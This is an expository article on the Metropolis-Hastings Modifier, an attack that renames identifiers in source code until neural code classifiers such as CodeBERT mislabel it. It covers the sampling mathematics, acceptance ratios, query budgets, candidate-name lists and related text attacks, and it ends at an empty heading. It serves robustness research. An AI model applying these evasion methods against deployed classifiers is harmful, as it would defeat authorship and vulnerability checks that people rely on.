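# Metropolis-Hastings sampling of identifier renamings as an attack on code classifiers

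## Code classifiers, renaming and the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier (MHM) is an attack on neural networks that classify source code. It changes only a program's identifiers, the names a programmer chooses for variables, functions and parameters, until the network misclassifies the program. Identifiers don't affect what a program computes, so a network that judged programs purely by what they do would give the same answer before and after a renaming, but many networks don't. Zhang, Li and colleagues introduced the attack in *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (2020). They based it on a sampling algorithm that physicists published in 1953 for simulating systems of molecules.

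### What a code classifier does

A code classifier takes a program's source code and returns a probability for each label in a fixed set. It predicts the label with the highest probability, so if it returns 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for three labels, it predicts the first. It is trained on a large number of programs whose correct labels are known.

Functionality classification means predicting which problem a program solves, such as testing whether a number is prime. Mou, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, set up the version that most later work uses. They downloaded student submissions from a teaching site that marks programs automatically, kept 104 programming problems with 500 programs each, and used the problem number as the label. This dataset is called Open Judge, or OJ. Their network reached 94.0% accuracy,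 compared with about 1% for random guessing.

Authorship attribution means predicting which programmer wrote a program. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, used Python files by 70 contestants in Google Code Jam, a yearly programming competition, with about ten files per person. The classifier has to pick which of the 70 wrote a file it has not seen in training, and their best model was right 90.35% of the time. Code Jam suits the task because the contestants all solve the same problems, so a classifier can't identify someone by subject matter. However, accuracy can be much higher on contest code than on other code. Yemets and Horváth (2026), in *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms*, trained one type of model on both contest code and university coursework. It identified the right author 70.7%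 of the time among 1,000 contestants, but 0.2% of the time among 690 students, which is close to chance. Attack results on Code Jam may therefore not apply to other kinds of code.

Names play different roles in classifying programs by function and by author. Among the OJ programs, Zhang and colleagues found a variable called "sushu", the romanised Chinese for "prime number". A classifier can use such a hint without learning anything about primes, so a renaming that fools a functionality classifier exposes a shortcut. In authorship work, names are legitimate evidence. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026) lists naming conventions among the personal habits that the field sets out to measure. An authorship classifier's failure after renaming is therefore easier to excuse, because the renaming has also removed some real information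 about the author.

### How names enter the models

Renaming identifiers can change a classifier's prediction only if the names are part of its input. The network of Mou and colleagues takes as input the syntax tree, a diagram of a program's grammatical structure in which each node stands for a construct such as a loop, an addition or a variable. It distinguishes only 44 kinds of node and treats variables the same whatever their names. A consistent renaming leaves this input unchanged, so no renaming attack could work on this network. Its 94.0% accuracy also shows that a classifier can do well on OJ without using names.

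The models that researchers attack with MHM take identifiers as input. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a program one token (a name, symbol or keyword) at a time, updating a running memory. The LSTM that Zhang and colleagues trained on OJ was 92.9% accurate. *A Novel Neural Source Code Representation based on Abstract Syntax Tree*, by a separate team, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), introduced ASTNN. This model cuts the syntax tree into one small tree per statement, turns each into a vector, and processes the vectors in order. The identifiers are at the tips of the small trees, so they enter the calculation when the model computes the vectors. ASTNN reached 98.2% accuracy on OJ.

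Later work mostly attacks pre-trained models, which learn from a large general body of code before being adapted to a particular task. Feng, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBERT*, trained a network of 125 million parameters on GitHub code in six programming languages. In one of its two training tasks, they hid 15% of the tokens in a function and its documentation, and the network had to predict them from the rest. CodeBERT is a Transformer, a design in which the representation of each token draws on all the other tokens. *GraphCodeBERT* (2020) adds data flow to the training, which records which variable's value comes from which other variable. Renaming does not change the data flow, but the model still reads the names too. CodeT5 pairs one Transformer that encodes the input with another that generates output, and *CodeT5-RNN* (2026) describes a training task in which CodeT5 has to recognise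 and recover hidden identifiers. All three models learn to relate names to the code around them, which presumably helps their accuracy but also gives them a reliance on names that a renaming attack can exploit.

### Renaming without changing behaviour

Here is a short function in the language C that returns the larger of two numbers:

```c
int larger(int a, int b) {
    if (a > b) return a;
    return b;
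}
```

And here it is after a renaming of `a` to `argc`, the substitution that Zhang and colleagues use as their opening illustration:

```c
int larger(int argc, int b) {
    if (argc > b) return argc;
    return b;
}
```

Both versions return 7 when given 3 and 7. The compiler uses a name only to identify a stored value, so any other name works equally well as long as it refers to the same value everywhere.

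The new name must be a legal identifier. In most languages, this means it starts with a letter or an underscore and continues with letters, digits and underscores, so `2nd` is not allowed. It also must not be a keyword, such as `return` in C. The attacker must rename every occurrence of the variable. In the function above, `a` occurs three times, and missing the last one would leave the program referring to a variable that no longer exists.

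The new name must also not collide with one already in use. Renaming `a` to `b` would give the function two parameters called `b`, which a C compiler would reject. In Python, the error can be harder to notice, because a program in which two local variables have merged into one may still run and return the wrong answer.

Published attacks differ slightly in which renamings they allow. Zhang and colleagues rename any variable or function that the program itself declares, and require a new name that the program has not already declared. A program that calls the library function `printf` does not declare it, so the rule as stated would allow a variable to be renamed `printf`, and any call to the function within that variable's scope would then fail. Yang and colleagues require a new name that occurs nowhere in the code. They also rename only local variables, which is safer when the snippet is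 part of a larger project, because a function may have callers elsewhere.

### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. Zhang and colleagues define the term exactly for code. If a classifier labels a program *x* correctly, then a program *x̂* is an adversarial example for *x* if it obeys all the rules of the language, produces the same output as *x* on every legal input, and gets an incorrect label. A valid renaming always meets the first two requirements, which makes renaming a convenient attack because only the classifier's label needs checking. The definition places no condition on how the new names look to a person, and Yang and colleagues object to this omission.

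MHM assumes black-box access to the classifier under attack, called the attacked model, so the attacker can submit programs and read the labels and their probabilities but can't inspect the network's internals. White-box access would also reveal the network's parameters and its gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Yang and colleagues consider black-box access more realistic, since companies usually run such models on remote servers. Gradients would also be awkward to use here because they describe the effect of changing a number slightly, and a name such as `a` can't be changed by a tiny amount.

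Each program the attacker submits for a prediction is one query. Remote services often limit how often users can send queries, so an attack that needs thousands of queries per target program could succeed in a laboratory but have little practical use.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified programs for which the attack finds a misclassified renaming. Any wrong label counts as a success. If a model correctly classifies 180 of the 200 programs in a test set and the attack flips 90 of those, the rate is 90/180, or 50%. Yang and colleagues also leave out programs without local variables, because their attack has nothing to rename there. Success rates for two classifiers may not be directly comparable, because each classifier gets different programs right and the rates may therefore be computed on different sets. The rate also depends on how many attempts the attack is allowed,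 so an attack that gives up after 100 attempts can have a lower rate than the same attack with 1,000.

The budget matters because an attacker can try only a tiny fraction of the possible renamings. A program with five identifiers and a list of 5,000 possible names allows roughly 3 × 10^18 combinations. The model's probabilities give some guidance, since a renaming that lowers its confidence in the correct label may be worth building on even if the prediction hasn't changed yet. MHM uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm to choose which renamings to build on.

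### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm visits the members of a large collection at random, in chosen proportions. Statisticians call the members states and the proportions the target distribution, written π. If π(*y*) is twice π(*x*), the algorithm should, in the long run, visit *y* twice as often as *x*.

The visits form a Markov chain, which is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one and not on the route that led there. Each step has two parts. First comes a proposal: the algorithm, standing at *x*, picks a possible next state *y* with probability *q*(*x*, *y*), where the user is free to choose *q*. Then comes the acceptance step. The algorithm moves to *y* with probability

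α(*x*, *y*) = min{ 1, [π(*y*) *q*(*y*, *x*)] / [π(*x*) *q*(*x*, *y*)] }

and otherwise stays at *x*, which counts as another visit to *x*. Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published the rule in 1953 for symmetric proposals, where *q*(*x*, *y*) equals *q*(*y*, *x*). The two *q* terms then cancel and only π(*y*)/π(*x*) remains. W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. The extra terms correct for lopsided proposals: without them, a state that comes up as a proposal too often would get too many visits.

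As Cowan (2025) points out in *Monte Carlo Techniques*, the rule uses only ratios of π, so the user needs relative weights, not probabilities that add up to one. This avoids summing the weights of all the states, which is a large advantage when there are too many to list.

For example, a traveller might want to divide her days among three islands in a row in proportion to their weights, which are 1, 2 and 3. Each evening she tosses a coin to choose the island to her left or right. If there is no island on that side, she stays put. The proposals are symmetric, so she accepts a move with probability equal to the new island's weight divided by the current one's, or with certainty if that ratio exceeds one.

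From island 1 she proposes island 2 half the time and always accepts. From island 2 she proposes island 3 half the time and always accepts, and proposes island 1 half the time and accepts with probability 1/2, so she goes there on a quarter of evenings and stays on another quarter. From island 3 she proposes island 2 half the time and accepts with probability 2/3, so she leaves on a third of evenings. If she starts on island 1, her chances of being on each island develop like this:

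| Day | Island 1 | Island 2 | Island 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.343 | 0.454 |
| 10 | 0.169 | 0.334 | 0.497 |
| Long run | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.500 |

The last row is 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a ratio of 1:2:3. The course notes *Metropolis-Hastings Algorithm* get the same shares by solving for the long-run distribution directly.

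The proportions stay constant because, in the long run, she travels equally often in each direction between any two islands. She spends 1/6 of her evenings on island 1 and leaves for island 2 on half of those, so she makes that trip on 1/12 of all evenings. She spends 1/3 of her evenings on island 2 and leaves for island 1 on a quarter of those, which is also 1/12 of all evenings. The lecture notes *Metropolis–Hastings in discrete space* set out the general argument case by case. In short, the frequency of moves from *x* to *y* is π(*x*) *q*(*x*, *y*) α(*x*, *y*), which equals the smaller of π(*x*) *q*(*x*, *y*) and π(*y*) *q*(*y*, *x*), and this stays the same when *x* and *y* are swapped.

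Two details of the rule are necessary, though they may not look it. First, the traveller must sometimes move to a state with a lower weight. If she accepted only improvements, she would reach island 3 and never leave. Second, she must count the days on which she stays put. If she wrote in her diary only on days when she had moved, the shares of entries for islands 1, 2 and 3 would settle at 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3, and island 2 would wrongly appear to have the highest weight.

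The guarantee holds only if the proposals make it possible to get from any state to any other eventually, as Morrissey (2019) requires in *The Metropolis–Hastings Algorithm*, and the chain does not cycle through the states in a fixed rhythm. Even then, it applies only in the long run. The three islands came close to their proper shares in ten days, but that doesn't show how many steps a chain would need among 10^18 states. In MHM, the states are the renamed versions of a single program, their weights depend on how much probability the attacked model gives to wrong labels, and every proposal requires a query to that model.

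## The renaming chain and what it samples

MHM uses sampling to search for a renaming that the classifier gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues preferred sampling to optimisation and gradient methods, which they judged hard to apply to source code. Sampling also produces a sequence of examples instead of just one. This suits adversarial training, which needs many successful attack examples to add to the training data under their correct labels before retraining the model.

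### The target distribution

Let C(*x*)[*y*] be the probability that the attacked model C gives to the correct label *y* for program *x*. The error probability is one minus this, and the target distribution is

π(*x*) ∝ (1 − C(*x*)[*y*]) · X₁(*x*) · … · Xₖ(*x*)

Each X term is 1 if the program satisfies one of the language's rules and 0 if it doesn't, so a program that won't compile has zero weight. A valid renaming leaves every X term at 1, so its weight is the error probability. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.96 under one renaming and 0.98 under another, the chain should visit the first twice as often.

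The weight does not depend on whether the predicted label is wrong. With two labels this makes no difference, since the prediction is wrong exactly when the error probability exceeds 0.5. With the 104 labels of the OJ dataset it can matter. If the model gives the correct label 0.45 under one renaming and some wrong label 0.50, the attack succeeds with weight 0.55. If another renaming gives the correct label 0.40 and none of the other 103 labels as much as that, the prediction is still right, but the weight is 0.60. The target distribution therefore favours programs for which the model gives the correct label a low probability, and MHM has to check separately whether the predicted label has changed.

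### One step of the chain

MHM begins each step by picking an old name *s* uniformly from S(*x*), the set of variables and functions that the program declares. It then picks a new name *t* uniformly from T(*x*), a set of candidate names that the program does not already declare, and replaces every *s* with *t* to get the proposed program *x′*. MHM does not favor similar names, so `count` is as likely to become `maxindex` as `cnt`.

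The probability of proposing *x′* from *x* is 1/|S(*x*)| × 1/|T(*x*)|, where the bars denote the size of a set. Putting this into the Metropolis-Hastings rule gives

α\* = [(1 − C(*x′*)[*y*]) / (1 − C(*x*)[*y*])] × [|S(*x*)| · |T(*x*)|] / [|S(*x′*)| · |T(*x′*)|]

Zhang and colleagues drop the second factor, so the acceptance ratio is the error probability after the renaming divided by the error probability before it. MHM always accepts the renaming if the ratio is at least one, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the ratio.

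If a renaming lowers the correct label's probability from 0.98 to 0.95, the error probability rises from 0.02 to 0.05, a ratio of 2.5, and MHM accepts. If the renaming raises the correct label's probability from 0.98 to 0.99, the ratio is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, so MHM accepts half the time. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 gives 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. MHM is more likely to accept this last change, though it is ten times as large, because the rule uses the ratio of the error probabilities rather than their difference. Small changes therefore affect the ratio strongly when the model is nearly certain, as it usually is at the start of an attack.

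### Algorithm 1

The paper sets out the whole procedure as Algorithm 1. Its inputs are the model, a correctly classified program, a maximum number of iterations *m*, the number of adversarial examples wanted, and the number of candidate names *c*. In slightly tidied notation, it runs as follows:

```
current ← original program;  k ← 1;  found ← empty list
V ← all legal identifiers in the vocabulary
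while k < m:
    S ← identifiers declared in current
    s ← random member of S
    T ← c names from V that are not in S
    t ← random member of T
    proposed ← current with every s replaced by t
    ratio ← error(proposed) / error(current)
    u ← random number between 0 and 1
    if u < ratio:
        current ← proposed
        if the model mislabels current: add it to found
    k ← k + 1
return found
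```

The comparison with *u* implements the acceptance rule, since a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.75 three quarters of the time. Each pass needs one new query, for the proposed program, because the current program's error probability is already known.

The printed version is harder to follow because it uses *t* for both the step counter and the new name, so following it literally would overwrite the counter with a name such as `argc`. It also computes the set S and the denominator of the ratio from *x*, the original program, although the replacement happens in the current one. Read literally, this means that after `a` had become `argc`, S would still contain `a` and not `argc`, so a later step could also rename `b` to `argc` and merge the two variables.

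Keeping the original program's error probability as the denominator would cause a less visible problem. Suppose the original program has error probability 0.02, the chain has reached 0.40, and the next proposal has 0.03. Relative to the current program, the ratio is 0.075, so MHM would probably reject the proposal. Relative to the original, the ratio is 1.5, so MHM would certainly accept it and lose nearly all its progress. The paper's derivation of the ratio defines *x′* as the result of renaming *s* to *t* in *x*, so *x* must be the current program there, and that is surely the intended reading of the algorithm too.

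The loop also has no test for having found enough examples. It continues until the counter reaches *m*, even if the first proposal succeeded.

### A short run by hand

The table follows five steps of a possible attack on the function `larger` from the previous section. The probabilities are invented.

| Step | Proposed renaming | Correct-label probability | Ratio | *u* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
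| 1 | `a` → `argc` | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Reject |
| 2 | `b` → `tmp` | 0.98 → 0.95 | 2.50 | any | Accept |
| 3 | `a` → `len` | 0.95 → 0.60 | 8.00 | any | Accept |
| 4 | `tmp` → `k` | 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.32 | Accept |
| 5 | `larger` → `sum` | 0.70 → 0.35 | 2.17 | any | Accept |

At step 4 the chain moves to a program that the model classifies more confidently, as the Metropolis-Hastings rule sometimes requires. At step 5 the attack succeeds if some wrong label has a probability above 0.35. By then the attack has used six queries, including one for the original program.

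### When the proposal terms cancel

Dropping the second factor of α\* is legitimate if that factor equals one. Zhang and colleagues call dropping it an approximation and justify it by assuming that T(*x′*) is the same set as T(*x*). The two sets can't be the same. T(*x*) contains the new name *t*, but T(*x′*) excludes it because *x′* already declares *t* and the rules forbid reusing names. However, the assumption is stronger than necessary, because only the sizes of the sets enter the formula.

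With a fixed vocabulary, renaming *s* to *t* does not change the number of declared identifiers. The number of unused names also stays the same, because *t* leaves the unused set and *s* joins it. The factor is therefore exactly one, and the simple ratio is the correct Metropolis-Hastings ratio. This also holds if MHM draws a fresh random batch of *c* names at each step, since every unused name is then equally likely overall to be proposed.

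There is one exception even with a fixed list. If a variable's original name is not in the vocabulary, MHM can replace it but can never propose it again. The full rule would give such a move an acceptance probability of zero, because the reverse move is impossible. MHM sensibly ignores this, since otherwise it could never rename such a variable.

Cancellation fails when the list of candidates depends on the name being replaced. Suppose an attacker offers only names similar to the current one, and `i` has 10 such neighbours, including `idx`, while `idx` has 40, including `i`. The chain proposes `idx` from `i` with probability 1/10, but `i` from `idx` with probability 1/40. The correct acceptance ratio for moving from `i` to `idx` is the error ratio multiplied by 1/4, and without that correction the chain would visit `idx` too often. Suggestions from a language model can avoid this problem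 if the attacker hides every occurrence of the variable before requesting them. The list is then the same whichever name the variable currently has, and uniform draws from it are symmetric as long as the current name is on the list.

An incorrect acceptance ratio changes only how often the chain visits each program. A valid renaming that changes the label is still a successful attack, however the search found it.

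### Does the chain converge?

Zhang and colleagues say that the chain is "aperiodic and ergodic" because renaming is invertible, and that MHM therefore eventually converges. These are the two conditions from the previous section, where aperiodic means that the chain has no fixed cycle and ergodic means that it can reach any state from any other. Both conditions hold in ordinary use, but neither follows from invertibility.

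If a program has two variables, `a` and `b`, and the vocabulary contains only those two names, MHM can't reach the valid renaming that swaps them, because there is no unused name to move either variable to. With a third name, `c`, the swap takes three steps: `a` becomes `c`, `b` becomes `a`, and `c` becomes `b`. In general, one spare name is enough to connect all the arrangements, and real vocabularies have thousands.

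The chain can also fail to be aperiodic. With one variable, two names and equal error probabilities, MHM always proposes the other name and always accepts it, so it alternates between the two forever, even though every move is invertible. A third name makes the chain aperiodic, because it can then return to its starting point in either two steps or three. Any chance of rejection does the same, because the chain can then stay where it is.

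*Fraud's Bargain Attack* (Ni, Sun and Liu, 2023), a later Metropolis-Hastings attack on English text, contains a similar slip. It states a theorem that its proposal process is aperiodic, but the proof shows only reachability, meaning that the process can turn any text into any other by inserting all the words of the second and then deleting all the words of the first. The process is aperiodic because it often leaves a word in place after selecting it for removal, but the proof doesn't use this fact.

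For an attacker, the larger problem is that the guarantee about long-run proportions doesn't promise a misclassified program, since there may be none. A run of a few hundred steps is also unlikely to come close to those proportions. In *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, Ni, Sun and Liu (2024) tried to measure convergence for several text attacks using total variation distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. They report 0.89 for their own best attack on a version of the language model BERT and 1.14 for an older Metropolis-Hastings attack. The usual form of this measure can't exceed 1, so they presumably used the form that runs from 0 to 2, where 0.89 is still far from the zero that would indicate convergence.

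The examples that Algorithm 1 returns would not follow the target distribution even after an unlimited run, because MHM records a program only when it accepts a move. The standard algorithm also counts a repeat visit to the current program when it rejects a move. The chain stays longest at the programs with the highest error probabilities, so leaving out repeat visits under-represents those programs, though this makes no difference to an attacker who needs only one success.

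### How strongly the target favours success

The calculations from here to the discussion of simulated annealing use simple made-up cases to show what the paper's rule implies. These calculations are not in the paper.

Suppose a program has one identifier that MHM can rename, and there are 1,000 possible names. The error probability is 0.02 for 990 of them and 0.9 for the other 10, and we assume the model gets the label wrong with any of those 10. Their total weight is 10 × 0.9 = 9, and the total for the rest is 990 × 0.02 = 19.8. In the long run, the chain spends 9/28.8, or about 31%, of its time on the 10 successful names.

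That is much better than the 1% that uniform random visits would give, but the chain still spends more than two thirds of its time on names that don't work. Either of the two oddities in the printed algorithm would lower the share. With the original program's error probability of 0.02 as a permanent denominator, MHM would accept every proposal and the share would fall to 1%. With the correct denominator but only accepted moves counted, the ten names would make up 1.4% of the entries, because the chain rarely leaves them.

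The target concentrates weakly because error probabilities can't exceed one. A program with error probability 0.9 can have at most 45 times the weight of one with 0.02, however rare it is. When several identifiers are free to vary, successful combinations may be one in a million, and a 45-fold advantage then makes only about one in 22,000 of the chain's steps successful. The target is much more concentrated when the model is extremely confident. If the 990 ordinary names had an error probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.02, the chain would spend 99% of its time on the other ten. But extreme confidence can also make MHM's ratio impossible to compute, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of one to exactly one, which makes the denominator zero.

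### When the acceptance rule saves queries

An attacker usually cares about the wait for the first success, not the long-run share. With a single renameable identifier, the acceptance rule does not shorten that wait, because each proposal draws a new name uniformly, regardless of what the chain accepted earlier. In the example above, each proposal has about a 1% chance of being one of the ten good names, so the first success takes about 100 proposals on average. Trying the names in random order without repeats would take about 91.

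The 31% comes entirely from how long the chain stays among the ten names after finding one. It stays for about 45 steps on average before moving back to an ordinary name, so it spends 45 of every 145 steps, or 31%, on those names. Staying there doesn't help an attack that stops at its first success.

The rule can help only when several renamings combine. Suppose two identifiers each have 1,000 possible names, 10 of them helpful. One helpful name raises the error probability from 0.02 to 0.20, and the label changes only when both identifiers have helpful names. MHM needs about 100 proposals to find the first helpful name, which it accepts. Each later step has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the second but about a 1 in 20 chance of losing the first, because MHM proposes an ordinary name for that identifier almost half the time and accepts it one time in ten. It usually has to start again several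 times. The table compares the average number of proposals before the first success under different rules.

| Rule | Average proposals |
|---|---|
| Draw both names afresh each time | 10,000 |
| Change one name at a time and accept everything | 10,200 |
| MHM's acceptance ratio | 1,290 |
| MHM's ratio, squared | 399 |
| Accept only if the error probability does not fall | 300 |

MHM is about eight times as fast as random search here, but it takes more than four times as long as the last rule, hill climbing. Accepting worse programs slows it down in this example. The usual argument for accepting them is that hill climbing can get stuck. If a helpful name on its own lowered the error probability from 0.02 to 0.01, hill climbing would never accept it and never succeed. MHM would eventually succeed, but after about 20,200 proposals, twice as many as drawing both names at random would take. So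 the acceptance rule helps when each renaming moves the model part of the way towards an error, and then a greedier rule may do better still. Experiments are needed to show how often real programs are like this.

Experiments on text provide some evidence that an acceptance rule can matter a great deal. Ni and colleagues ran the word-changing process of Fraud's Bargain Attack both alone and with Metropolis-Hastings acceptance. Adding acceptance raised the success rate from 21.4% to 81.9% on news articles with a BERT classifier, and by 17 to 68 percentage points across eight combinations of dataset and model. Their rule also favors similarity to the original text, so some of the gain may come from limiting how far the text drifts as insertions and deletions accumulate. That problem does not arise when renaming a fixed set of identifiers.

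### Simulated annealing

Squaring the ratio, as in the table above, is equivalent to squaring every weight in the target distribution. In the earlier example with 1,000 names, this would raise the share of time the chain spends on the ten successful names from 31% to 95%. Cubing the weights would raise it to 99.9%. Simulated annealing increases the exponent gradually by dividing it by a temperature. The temperature starts high, so the chain explores freely, and then falls, so the chain becomes more like hill climbing. MHM in effect keeps the temperature at one throughout.

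DrLC (2020), in *main_attack.py*, a script that runs renaming attacks on OJ, includes both MHM and an annealed alternative. The alternative takes its new names from CodeBERT and always accepts a fall in the correct label's probability. It accepts a rise with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is the size of the rise and *T* is the temperature. By default, *T* is 0.8 at the first step and shrinks by a fifth at each step after that. For the two unfavourable moves considered earlier, the acceptance probabilities work out as follows:

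| Correct-label probability | MHM, any step | Annealing, step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.60 → 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.0002 |

The annealing rule uses the difference between the probabilities, so it treats the smaller rise as less serious, which reverses MHM's ordering. The script also ends the attack on a program after one rejection, whereas MHM would make another proposal. With the default settings, each annealing step can query the model on 50 candidate programs before choosing one, in addition to the queries it uses to decide which identifiers to change. DrLC (2020), in *process_log.py*, plots the success of both methods over 20 iterations, but an iteration is a poor unit of comparison when the number of queries it uses can vary so much.

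### Relatives in English text

MHM adapts an earlier attack on text classifiers, called MHA, by the same first author, Huangzhao Zhang. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, a paper that first appeared at a conference in 2019, gave it the target distribution

π(*x*) ∝ LM(*x*) · C(*ỹ*|*x*)

Here LM(*x*) is the probability a language model assigns to the sentence, which is higher for fluent English, and C(*ỹ*|*x*) is the probability the attacked model assigns to a particular wrong label *ỹ*. MHA goes through the words in order and proposes to replace, insert or delete one. For a replacement, it uses language models to shortlist 30 words that fit the context, then draws one with probability proportional to the target distribution. This requires a query for each shortlisted word. A white-box version also uses the attacked model's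 gradients to choose the shortlist. The limit of 200 proposals and the shortlist of 30 follow a 2018 sentence generator by Miao and colleagues, which used Metropolis-Hastings sampling but was not designed for attacks.

On 1,000 film reviews, MHA succeeded 98.7% of the time with an average of 1,372 queries, and its chains accepted 17.9% of proposals. The white-box version succeeded 99.9% of the time with an average of 748 queries, and its chains accepted 34.4%. Acceptance rates were lower on a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, at 9.7% for MHA and 13.3% for the white-box version.

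MHM adapted MHA to code by replacing the fluency term with the rules of the programming language and targeting any wrong label instead of a particular one. It dropped insertion, deletion and gradients, and drew new names uniformly, so each proposal needed only one query. MHA never solved the problem of edits that change a sentence's meaning. In one of its examples, "a male has a device near his mouth" became "a man has a device near his car", which perhaps changes the correct answer too. Renaming a variable avoids this problem because it doesn't change the program's behaviour. But without the fluency term, MHM's target distribution doesn't penalize names that no programmer would choose.

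Later attacks on text restored some kind of quality measure and kept the proposal terms that MHM drops:

| Attack | Weight in the target distribution | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| MHA | Fluency × probability of a chosen wrong label | Replace, insert or delete a word |
| MHM | Error probability | Rename one identifier |
| Fraud's Bargain Attack | Capped error probability + λ × similarity to the original | Replace, insert or delete a word |
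| Reversible Jump Attack | Error probability × similarity to the original | Alter one more word or restore one |

Because of the cap in Fraud's Bargain Attack, once the correct label's probability falls to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of labels, only greater similarity can raise the weight. Adding the two terms instead of multiplying them makes the target much flatter. With four labels and λ set to 1, an unchanged text with error probability 0.02 has weight 0.02 + 1 = 1.02, and a successful attack with similarity 0.8 has weight 0.75 + 0.8 = 1.55, about 1.5 times as much. Under the product in the Reversible Jump Attack, the same two texts could have weights of 0.02 and 0.60, a ratio of 30.

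The Reversible Jump Attack lets the number of altered words rise and fall during the search. Ni and colleagues also added a second stage that tries to restore original words while keeping the attack successful. MHM has no such stage, and its target distribution does not favor keeping original names, so a long run can rename identifiers that did not contribute to the model's error.

All these methods need the model's probabilities. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to services that return only a label. MHM cannot run on such services, because a correct label alone gives the attacker no error probability to put in the ratio. LBA starts from a text that the model already misclassifies after random substitutions, then looks for a better one. It estimates which word positions matter from how often changes there have produced errors, and it queries the model only on candidates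 it has already accepted.

This saves queries but takes LBA further from Metropolis-Hastings theory. Guo and colleagues write that their adaptive target satisfies the condition for convergence as statistics accumulate, but the usual guarantee assumes a fixed target, and theirs changes with the history of the search. It may never stabilize, because it depends on the exponentials of raw counts. A position with 20 recorded successes gets about 148 times the weight of one with 15, and the gap can keep growing. Their proposal terms are also based on similarity, although the method draws candidate words at random. LBA is better understood as a search method that borrows the form of the Metropolis-Hastings acceptance rule, and much the same is true of MHM for runs of practical length.

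## Name lists and query budgets in the running code

To run Algorithm 1, an attacker needs a list of names to draw from, a maximum number of iterations *m* and a number of candidates *c*. Zhang and colleagues describe the list briefly and give no values for *m* or *c*, so everyone who runs MHM has to choose them. Two MHM experiments can therefore use quite different names, and one may allow more than ten times as many queries as the other.

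### Names from a vocabulary or a training set

MHM draws its replacements from a candidate vocabulary, which Zhang and colleagues build by taking an "overall vocabulary set" and keeping the entries that fit the naming rule. Their LSTM had a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and their ASTNN one of 8,878. The naming rule removes operators and punctuation but not keywords such as `return`, which also consist of letters, so an implementation needs a separate check for them.

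Taking candidate names from the attacked model's own vocabulary avoids wasting queries on names the model can't tell apart. A model with a fixed vocabulary usually has one vector for each token in it and a single shared vector for everything else. If `zqxv` and `blorp` are both missing from the vocabulary, the model receives the same input for either name, so testing the second wastes a query. Each name in the vocabulary gives the model a different input. However, the vocabulary is part of the model's internals, and a black-box attacker would not normally have it.

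The October 2020 attack script by DrLC, the MHM paper's first author, takes its names from the training set instead. When the user selects MHM, the script collects every distinct token in the training programs that fits the naming rule, except for some special names, presumably keywords and library functions. A later version, *main_attack_cls.py* (DrLC, 2020), loads the finished list from a file. An attacker can collect training names from a public dataset such as OJ, but a company is unlikely to publish the programs it used to train a private classifier. The attacker would then have to collect similar programs and hope that their names overlap with those in the training set.

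Names from the training set are attractive because the model may have learned to associate them with particular labels. Zhang and colleagues say that their change of `sushu` to `maxindex` removes a clue to the correct label and adds a clue to a wrong one. A name absent from the training set can remove a clue but is less likely to add one.

The later script also gives training-set names to the attack that DrLC developed as an alternative to MHM. That attack was supposed to use names suggested by CodeBERT, but by default it now draws random names from the same list as MHM, so the two differ only in how they search. Typing `False` on the command line does not turn this off, because the script converts the text to a truth value and Python treats any non-empty text as true.

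Shen (2023), in *Robustness Verification Method for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, uses a syntax-tree tool to extract a pool of variables, then runs MHM with that pool. A syntax tree distinguishes a variable from a function or a type by its position in the program, which a simple scan of the tokens can't do reliably. Shen applied this method to 12 sets of vulnerability prediction models, using data from three open-source projects.

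### Names from a language model

Yang and colleagues took their replacement names from a masked language model, which predicts hidden tokens from the surrounding code. They designed the list for their own renaming attack, ALERT, and then used the same list in MHM, a combination they call MHM-NS.

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT split long names into pieces, so `index2dict` becomes `index`, `2` and `dict`. For each occurrence of a variable, the language model predicts replacements for each piece, and the method joins them into up to 60 complete names. It puts each name into the program, computes the language model's vectors for that name, and keeps the 30 names whose vectors are most similar to the original's by cosine similarity. It then merges the lists from all occurrences and removes duplicates, keywords and illegal names.

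The limit of 30 therefore applies per occurrence, not per variable. A variable that occurs five times could have up to 150 candidates, although the lists for different occurrences probably overlap a good deal.

Joining pieces can produce odd names. The repository that Yang and colleagues released with their paper, *attack pretrain models of code*, contains a log in which MHM-NS replaces `oggstream` with `oggrun` and later with `ottsystem`. In the same program, it replaces `bitexact` with `bitextract` and then with `ittexract`. The first replacement for each name looks reasonable, but the second looks like a typing error.

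The repository also has a folder of names prepared in advance for each test program, so a variable keeps the same list however often MHM renames it. This avoids asymmetric proposals.

This method needs neither the attacked model's training data nor its final parameters. But Yang and colleagues generate the names with the same pre-trained model they built the attacked model from. An attacker can run CodeBERT because it is public, but has to know or guess that the classifier was built on it. A different language model could also suggest names, perhaps with less success. Preparing the list takes computing time but no queries to the attacked model.

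### Fixed lists and random strings

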